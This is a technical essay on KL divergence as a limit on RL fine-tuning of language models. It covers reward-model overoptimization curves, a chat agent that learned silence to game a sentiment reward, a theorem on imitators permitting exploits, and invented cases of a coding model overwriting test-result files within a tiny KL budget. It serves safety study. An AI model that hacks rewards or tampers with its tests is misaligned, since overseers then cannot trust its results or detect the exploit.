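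They tested this by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own responses, and two learned from fixed data. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with less KL divergence, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. None of the reinforcement learning runs had an explicit KL penalty.

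The paper also proves that, for a pass-or-fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL from its starting point. Besides other regularity conditions, the proof assumes that the policies the model can represent form a convex set, meaning roughly that any blend of two of them is also available. Real networks don't generally satisfy the convexity assumption, so the theorem makes the tendency plausible but doesn't imply that a real run ends near the two-class minimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the best possible policy at the same KL.

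Staying close to the original model seems to help a model keep its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right parity. A network that answers "2" for every even digit is always correct on those digits, but it has changed its answers far more than necessary. This extra change is the "within yes" term of the decomposition. A curve fitted to KL on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). Training the network to imitate the lowest-KL set of correct labels made it forget even less than reinforcement learning did.

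The R² of 0.96 applies only to the small digit network, a qualification missing from Lambert's slides, which repeat the figure. For language models, the R² was 0.71. Both figures use KL in the opposite direction from the one used so far, averaging over the original model's responses to inputs from the new task. The usual direction gave an R² of 0.93 on the digits, which is nearly as high. Readers comparing papers need to check the formulas because the names vary. Shenfeld and colleagues call the average over the original model's responses "forward" KL, while *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* uses "forward" for the average over the trained model's responses.

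### Bits supplied by the reward

Researchers also use bits to measure how much information a reward gives the model during training, which is a separate quantity from KL. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task). The average falls as the result becomes more predictable, to 0.81 bits if the model succeeds 25% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time. Imitation learning gets information from every token in an attempt, and there can be thousands, so reinforcement learning looks extremely inefficient by this count.

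Huan and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 47,000 math problems. One pass-or-fail result per problem provides at most 47,000 bits in total, or less than 6 kilobytes. Their method samples several attempts per problem, so the total was higher, but still tiny compared with the information in the solutions.

So few bits can be enough because the base model can already produce the new behavior, and the reward only has to indicate which of its existing behaviors to strengthen. Picking one behavior out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. By contrast, most of the information in an imitation example concerns wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The change in the weights then applies to every relevant prompt, and the KL adds up across prompts. Learning to refuse harmful requests adds at least 6.5 bits of KL per request, or at least 6,500 bits over a thousand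 requests, even if specifying the change took only 10 bits.

The reward supplies no information if every attempt fails, and this limits the training of rare behaviors much more than KL does. A behavior with a base rate of one in a million needs only about 20 bits of KL to become certain, but at that rate a model needs a million attempts on average to produce it once. Training can produce it sooner by first rewarding a related, more common behavior that makes the rare one more likely.

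## OpenAI's overoptimization experiments: reward plotted against KL

We can compute the minimum KL for a change in behavior without knowing whether the change is an improvement. To find out when further optimization starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the quality they want as KL grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their plots established KL from the reference policy as the usual horizontal axis for showing the amount of optimization.

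### A reward model in place of people

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then optimize a language model for its score. Checking at every stage whether people prefer the results would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and defined its score, the gold reward, as the true quality.

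The researchers sampled 100,000 pairs of responses and always labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. The reference policy, usually a model with 1.2 billion parameters, had already learned from human-written example answers. The researchers then optimized it for a proxy's score by either best-of-n or PPO, and most PPO runs used no KL penalty. They scaled the rewards so that the reference policy's average reward is zero and the gold reward has a variance of one.

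One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a muddled answer about tornadoes. Its proxy reward was far higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold reward was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

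The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over. The design also leaves out the errors people make when they judge responses.

### The fitted curves

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward rose with KL and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two formulas, writing d for the square root of KL:

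best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Because d² is the KL, the best-of-n curve equals α√KL − β·KL. The first term grows with the square root of KL, like the bound on reward gain for thin-tailed rewards, and the second subtracts β per nat.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the position of the best-of-n peak, α/(2β), as the maximum score.

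The paper shows its coefficients only in plots, so the ones in this example are invented.

| | Best-of-n (α = 0.6, β = 0.15) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 1 nat | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gain at 4 nats | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Gain at 10 nats | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Peak | 0.60 at 4 nats | 0.74 at 55 nats |
| Gain returns to zero | 16 nats | 403 nats |

In this example, the best-of-n gain peaks at n of about 147. For any coefficients, the best-of-n formula gives three quarters of the peak gain at a quarter of the peak's KL, and no gain at four times the peak's KL. Stopping too early therefore loses much less of the gain than stopping too late.

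Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is good evidence for the formula, because they couldn't have picked it to fit those results. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its coefficients at low KL and checked them at higher KL, but they had not chosen the formula in advance. It also can't be right near zero KL, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

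*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets the two coefficients using a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then also selects for high noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, gold reward rises on average by only half as much as proxy reward. The paper connects this kind of error with α. It can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why gold reward declines, because under these assumptions a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average.

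Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect most of the decline, and so most of β, to come from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which fits this explanation. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, though they thought their own models were not that capable.

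### What moves the peak

For a given optimization method and proxy, gold reward peaked at a fairly predictable KL. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

More training data for the proxy helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data.

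Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their argument treats response quality as a set of independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, of which only a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The data can therefore do no more than identify the best of about 2pM candidates. The usual limits for normal rewards, σ√(2 log N) for the best of N draws and σ√(2K) for a budget of K nats, then give

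gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more KL can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats of useful KL.

They tested how the peak grows with M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They took n as high as 8,192, which corresponds to a KL of about 8 nats. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The slow growth is therefore much better established than the exact formula. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but √(log M) fitted the larger proxies best.

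Collecting new comparisons during training can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to a run split into k rounds, with a new proxy trained for each. If α and β stay the same and every round covers a distance d/k, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of the original gain plus βd log k. With the invented coefficients above, three rounds covering a total distance equal to that of the old peak would raise the gain from 0.74 to about 1.55.

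The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, as its authors noted. In later simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

### Curves with other shapes

A rise followed by a fall is one of four patterns in gold reward that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes for best-of-n and related methods. Gold reward can also improve steadily, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. At large n, the outcome depends on the responses the proxy ranks highest. If quality gets worse as the proxy score rises among those responses, gold reward eventually falls as n grows.

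In one of their examples, the proxy reward x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). The true reward peaks around the 92nd percentile of the proxy reward and falls to zero at the top. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). This average is highest at n = 12 and 13, where the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats. By n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, it has fallen to less than a fifth of the reference policy's average.

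Wahi computed an example with five possible responses, in which the shape of the true reward curve depends on which responses the proxy overrates. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor responses, best-of-n raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8, where the KL divergence is about 1.1 nats. The true reward then falls toward 0.10 as n grows and best-of-n selects the worse of those two responses more often. When the proxy overrates the most common response, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start.

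Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough under certain conditions. They apply it to best-of-n with any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 65th and 75th percentiles of the proxy's ranking or between the 99.85th and 99.95th, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the average true reward rises to 0.15 at n = 3, drops to 0.02 by n = 20, and climbs to about 0.38 near n = 1,100 before falling for good. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the higher peak. Real reward models may rarely behave this way, but best-of-n doesn't rule it out.

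A later experiment repeated the OpenAI design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter proxies, scoring 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward peaked and then fell, the tuning method used in the experiment could stop best-of-n near the peak. Soft best-of-n reached the peak value at a suitable setting. When the proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was the reference policy. The tuning method needs gold rewards for a sample of responses, so a developer who has only the proxy can't use it.

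### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to start lowering it. Best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, so its KL grows roughly with log n. PPO starts each update from the policy the previous update produced, and without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

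PPO's extra KL comes from the way training changes the model, not from the goal of high reward at low KL. For evenly spread proxy rewards, Khalaf and colleagues show that a version of best-of-n with a random number of draws comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL possible for the same average proxy reward. An ideal reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty would reach that minimum, so its curve on the plot would look much like best-of-n's.

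Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. Proxy reward was thus a better common scale than KL in these experiments, though it only works for comparing runs that use the same proxy.

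A KL budget taken from one method can therefore be badly wrong for another. In the invented example, best-of-n has lost a third of its peak gain by 10 nats, while reinforcement learning is still improving and has reached 79% of its own peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

They also tried several strengths of KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty made KL level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left the penalty out of their other runs.

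*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims instead that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit but cautioned that their result might be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. In their experiments, this slowed the growth of KL from the reference policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they couldn't explain why. Developers have since compared newer coding models trained with and without a penalty.

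### Small distances and larger errors

Gao and colleagues wrote that KL can mislead because incidental drift can increase a policy's KL without affecting either reward. They also warned that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change behavior within a small KL budget. Their experiments didn't test for such changes, because the curves average over many prompts.

Wahi gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand, with three possible responses that each have probability 1/3 under the reference policy. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average proxy error is therefore the probability of the second response.

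| Policy | Probabilities | KL in nats | Average proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Nearer | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The farther policy has about 20 times the KL of the nearer one but exploits the proxy much less, because it moved probability away from the overrated response. Wahi compares two sets of policies, each of which also includes the reference policy. The largest error in the farther set is therefore the reference policy's 0.33, which is still below the nearer set's 0.40.

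The example proves that a larger KL doesn't imply a larger error. It is less alarming as an example of an exploit within a small KL budget, because the reference policy already gave the overrated response a third of the time, and moving 0.013 nats away from that policy raised the response's probability by less than 7 percentage points.

Wahi also derives a limit on how much the error can change. If the proxy's error on any response lies within a range of width w, the average error can differ from the reference policy's by at most w·√(KL/2). At 0.013 nats this is 0.082w, and the nearer policy's change of 0.067 is close to that. The limit is the same for increases and decreases, so it doesn't show which way the error will move. At 2 nats it equals w, the largest change any policy could produce, so it offers no protection at a budget of 10 nats.

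## A chat agent limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation

Gao and colleagues warned that a small KL budget might still allow a well-targeted change in behavior, but their experiments didn't test for one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving a chat agent a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and the agent used most of them to stop talking. They also proved a theorem about why KL limits may fail when the reference policy only imitates the people whose behavior we trust. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

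### The teacher and the student

The agent writes the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, writes the student's. The researchers used Mixtral's base version, which was trained only to predict text. The same model is the reference policy for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends once the transcript reaches 256 tokens, and training maximizes the sum of the rewards. The score is only a proxy for good teaching, though in ordinary conversations a cheerful student may well be a sign of it.

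Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty and couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to stop that strategy also kept the agent from learning anything.

They therefore built the budget into the policy network. At each token, the network outputs changes to Mixtral's next-token probabilities and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program blends the changed distribution with Mixtral's own so that the KL at that token matches the chosen amount, if the proposed changes are large enough to reach it. It then subtracts the sampled token's log ratio from the budget. If the sampled token is less likely under the agent than under Mixtral, the log ratio is negative and the budget grows. The fraction starts at 1/16 per token, and training can raise or lower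 it depending on the situation.

The researchers trained each agent with PPO for 6 million steps, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first half. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to collect much less reward than the others. Dropping it is reasonable for finding out what 10 nats allow, but we can't use the remaining runs to judge how reliably training finds the exploit.

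### The switch to silence

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student mostly fell silent too. The classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but empty turns are short, so many more of them fit into a 256-token episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 30 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 6 tokens and earns 0.5. Eight ordinary exchanges fit into the episode and earn 7.2, while 40 silent ones earn 20. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

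The 10-nat budget was too small for the agent to make the change in spacing or to make every reply empty. The agent still used almost all of it on moving toward silence, with moderate success.

A large part of the KL came from the first few empty replies. Further silence added very little, because a language model readily continues a pattern already in the text. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose Mixtral would leave the teacher's first reply empty once in 1,000 conversations, the second once in 20 after an empty first reply, the third once in 3, the fourth 90% of the time and every later one 99.9% of the time. An agent that is always silent then accumulates 6.9 nats on the first reply, 3.0 on the second and 1.1 on the third, but only about 0.14 on the next 37 combined. The total of 11.1 nats is well within a budget of 20. By the two-class formula, a budget of 10 nats would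 let the agent stay silent throughout about 92% of conversations.

The penalty may have been so hard to tune because a beta high enough to deter silence leaves little room to improve ordinary teaching. Silence raises the reward by 12.8 and uses 11.1 nats, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if beta exceeds about 1.15. Ordinary teaching could gain at most 0.8, by raising eight scores from 0.9 to 1. At that beta, the penalty would cancel a gain of 0.8 after less than 0.7 nats of change.

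The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model already old in 2024, to compare pairs of transcripts. The model usually preferred the less optimized teacher and judged that teacher more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
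| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. A stronger judge or a panel of people would have given better evidence, but it isn't hard to tell whether a teacher is silent or talking.

### Longer conversations with the same budget

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation dilutes the change by retraining the agents on episodes of 512 tokens. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though doubling the length at a fixed total halves the average per-token KL and would be expected to make the agent look more like Mixtral at any given point.

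In the invented example, another 40 silent replies add only 0.04 nats. The agent uses most of its KL once, at the start, and a longer conversation only adds more text after that. An agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same per-token average as one with 10 nats over 256, yet it was silent much more of the time. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

Common training code makes total KL harder to control than it looks. Adding up token-level estimates, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes as the common method, is a sound way to measure total KL. Using the gradients of those token-level terms to update the model causes a problem, because each token also affects the text that follows and so the KL at later positions. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the token-level method leaves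 out this effect and so gives at best part of the gradient of total KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise explains that each token's term in the full gradient includes the log ratios of that token and all later ones, while the token-level version includes only the token's own.

Suppose an opening word leads to a passage where the two policies differ by 5 nats. The full gradient makes the opening word less likely. The token-level version only reduces the differences inside the passage, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid starting it.

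Tang and Munos also found a more basic error. If a program differentiates the log ratio of a sampled response as its loss, the update averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. A popular, less noisy estimate does restrain the policy, but it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. They warned that such problems might affect the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and they found similar losses in the published pseudocode for GRPO. A reported beta is therefore weak evidence of how tightly a run limited total KL, and measuring the total on finished conversations is more informative.

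### The model and the people it imitates

The chat agent's budget limits its distance from Mixtral, but we would like to limit its distance from the people whose text Mixtral learned to predict. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent is probably farther from the people. If an agent always does something and stays within 10 nats of its reference policy, the reference policy must do the same thing with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people even when it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

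This is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. It also treats the behavior as certain, but the 10-nat agent only partly managed to stay silent. By the two-class formula, an agent that shows a behavior in 90% of conversations is more than 10 nats from the people only if their rate is below about 1 in 96,000. For an agent that shows it in half of conversations, their rate must be below about 1 in 2 billion. Mixtral's training text may also contain broken transcripts and blank dialogue worksheets, in which empty lines are common. The conclusion still seems likely to me for an agent that is silent nearly all the time, but 22,026 is not a precise threshold.

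*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) later avoided the guesswork by using a language model as the source of truth. The researchers trained one model to imitate this "oracle" and a second to imitate the first. With a fixed set of training examples, the second model over-optimized its match to the first, which was an imperfect copy of the oracle. Generating fresh examples during training effectively countered this, and the researchers identified data diversity as the main reason. Imitating an imperfect model was enough to cause over-optimization, even with no reward model to exploit.

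KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which implies that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Suppose trusted people never delete a user's files, while their imitator does so in 1% of conversations. The KL between them, averaged over what the people do, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people.

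A finite gap can also be large. If the people delete files once in a billion conversations, the imitator once in a thousand, and the agent half the time, the agent is 2.8 nats from the imitator and 9.7 nats from the people.

The problem comes from the direction of the KL. Training on human text reduces the KL averaged over human responses, which depends very little on how much probability the imitator gives to responses people never write. But the agent's budget limits the KL averaged over the agent's own responses, which may be ones people never write.

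### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for exploits

A better imitator would not solve this, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies even to an imitator that reasons ideally. Such an imitator considers every computer program that could have generated the observed behavior and weights each one by how well it predicted that behavior. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

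Suppose an event occurs for the first time, such as a step counter reaching ten million. For any program in the imitator's collection, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The second program is Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. No amount of human data from before the event changes this ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

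We can do this for every program in the collection, so when the event occurs, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to the high-reward policy. The imitator's probability for a sequence of actions is a weighted average over its programs, so it is at least 2^−Δ times the probability under that policy. The log of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is the KL divergence. The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2, but the proof gives Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

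The extra length Δ covers descriptions of the event, the reward and a number that sets how good a policy to search for. It also includes a constant for the planning code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting. As in the chat experiment, the agent uses the budget only when it changes its behavior, and can then continue the new behavior indefinitely. It can also wait for the event by imitating the reference policy, which uses none of the budget.

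The researchers call the constant small, but a short program can still be long compared with a KL budget. A hundred bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't prove that 10 or 20 nats are enough for a near-optimal plan. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that acts over one very long history under a limit on average per-token KL. At 0.01 nats per token, its budget reaches 555 nats after 55,500 tokens.

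More human data barely helps. It rules out switches that depend on events in the data, but some other simple event will not have happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of particular time steps as events, because a step number such as ten to the power of a million is enormous but takes only a few words to describe.

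The theorem is about reward, and concluding that the agent would cause harm requires a further assumption. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, the researchers suppose that a capable agent could get near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that sets it. The chat experiment doesn't test this assumption, but it does support the claim that an imitator leaves some probability on simple, unhuman behavior and that reinforcement learning can amplify it. However, the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and six retained runs in one environment are a small test. Cohen and colleagues wrote that their base model and training were too weak to validate the theory directly.

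They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, does worse even if the reference policy copies the people perfectly. A limit of 1% lets an agent move 1% of its probability to an action that the people would never take, whereas a finite KL limit rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability. They also prove that the best policy under a total variation limit makes an action more likely only if that action maximizes expected reward.

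### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL budget and changes the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed a pessimistic imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person what to do.

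Suppose one hypothesis gives a 60% probability to answering a question, 40% to declining and 0% to deleting a file, while an equally plausible one gives 50%, 40% and 10%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and deletes the file 5% of the time, so an agent could make deletion certain using 3 nats of KL divergence. The pessimistic imitator answers 50% of the time, declines 40%, asks for help 10% and never deletes the file, so any finite limit on the agent's KL divergence from it rules out deletion.

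If the true description of the people is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. An agent's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so an agent kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The true description stays in the set with high probability if it was among the initial hypotheses and the rule for dropping hypotheses is cautious enough.

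Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight required a choice, and it asked for help on about 4% of those. They also proved that the probability of asking falls toward zero in the long run.

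Nobody has tested the remedy on a language model, because the exact method is intractable and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation. One obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models could all miss the same important hypothesis.

The remedy also needs people on hand to answer. If the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9, an agent that acts at every step accumulates at least 0.105 nats per step and uses up 10 nats within 95 steps. The proposal therefore lets the agent decline to act. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found a related problem with reference policies that were too certain. When the researchers kept a policy's average action fixed and narrowed the spread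 around it, the KL terms exploded and learning slowed or stopped.

Another approach is to train the reward model to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy did better without the penalty and performed well despite a large KL. This is encouraging evidence that a large KL is harmless when the reward is hard to exploit, although a reward model can still be wrong in situations its training didn't cover.

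Imitation may also limit what an agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if we can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. A third argued that rewards may extrapolate further, because we can recognize a cure for malaria even if we wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

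Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. It suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal in summary as well as token by token. A summary depends only on the conversation's text, so the KL between summaries can't exceed the KL between conversations, and a second 10-nat limit on the summaries would add nothing. The check could help if the summaries had a tighter limit, or a separate reference model that better captures how rarely a real teacher says nothing for a whole lesson.

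## A rare exploit within a small average KL

The chat agent with a 20-nat budget fell silent so often that anyone reading a few transcripts would have noticed. A rare exploit needs far less KL and is much harder to notice.

Consider an invented coding model. Its reference policy cheats on its tests, by overwriting the file that records the results, in one response in a billion. After training, the model cheats in one response in a thousand, and the relative probabilities of all its other responses stay the same. By the two-class formula, the KL per response is

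0.001 · log(0.001/0.000000001) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats.

Cheating has become a million times more likely, which gives each cheating response a log ratio of 13.8. But KL averages the log ratio over the optimized policy's responses, so this large value gets a weight of only 0.001. Every other response becomes 0.1% less likely, with a log ratio of −0.001. Over a million responses a day, the optimized policy cheats about 1,000 times daily, while the reference policy would cheat about once in three years.

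A KL of 0.0128 nats is tiny compared with real training. The math training by Huan and colleagues came to about 42 nats for a 500-token solution, more than 3,000 times as much.

| Rate of cheating after training | Increase from one in a billion | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 0.000006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million times | 0.0128 |
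| 1 in 100 | 10 million times | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million times | 1.75 |

The KL depends much more on how often the trained model cheats than on how rare cheating was before training. With a base rate of one in a trillion, reaching one in a thousand would take 0.0197 nats instead of 0.0128. The same 0.0128 nats could raise a behavior's rate from 1% to just under 3% at most. A small KL therefore keeps common behaviors close to their old rates but allows enormous relative increases in rare ones.

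Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a similar formula for a policy that copies the reference policy most of the time and gives one particular response in a fraction α of cases. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, and α is small but much larger than p, the KL is about α · log(α/p). They apply the formula to a string of tokens found by an automated search for high reward. The reference policy, Llama 2-chat, gives this string a log probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would result in a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

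KL does restrain exploits that depend on one exact, bizarre string. Producing that string in even one response in a thousand would take 1.3 nats of average KL. Cheating on tests takes less KL because many different programs can do it, and their probabilities add up to the base rate of cheating.

The invented policy is also optimal for certain rewards. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/beta), so cheating becomes a million times more likely if it earns about 13.8 times beta more than other responses. With a beta of 0.05, that gap is 0.69, and a gap of 1.04 would make cheating half of all responses. The optimal policy therefore leaves this exploit rare only within a fairly narrow range of rewards, although real training often stops well before reaching that policy.

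Finding the exploit is a bigger obstacle, because training would take a billion attempts on average to produce it once. The calculation shows what a small KL permits, but not how often training produces such a model.

### An exploit confined to rare prompts

An exploit can also be common on a few prompts and absent everywhere else. Suppose a bug in the testing program lets submitted code overwrite its own results, but only in tasks that use an unusual file format, which make up 1 prompt in 10,000. The trained model always uses the bug on these prompts, and its KL from the reference policy on them is 50 nats. The two policies are identical on all other prompts, so the average KL is 50/10,000, or 0.005 nats.

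Fifty nats is enough to make a response certain when the reference policy would give it about once in 5 × 10²¹ tries. The average KL stays small because the 9,999 unaffected prompts each contribute zero. The average also depends on which prompts the developer uses. On a test set of only tasks in the unusual format, the same model would have an average KL of 50 nats. A customer who works only with that format would get the exploit every time, even though it appears in one response in 10,000 overall.

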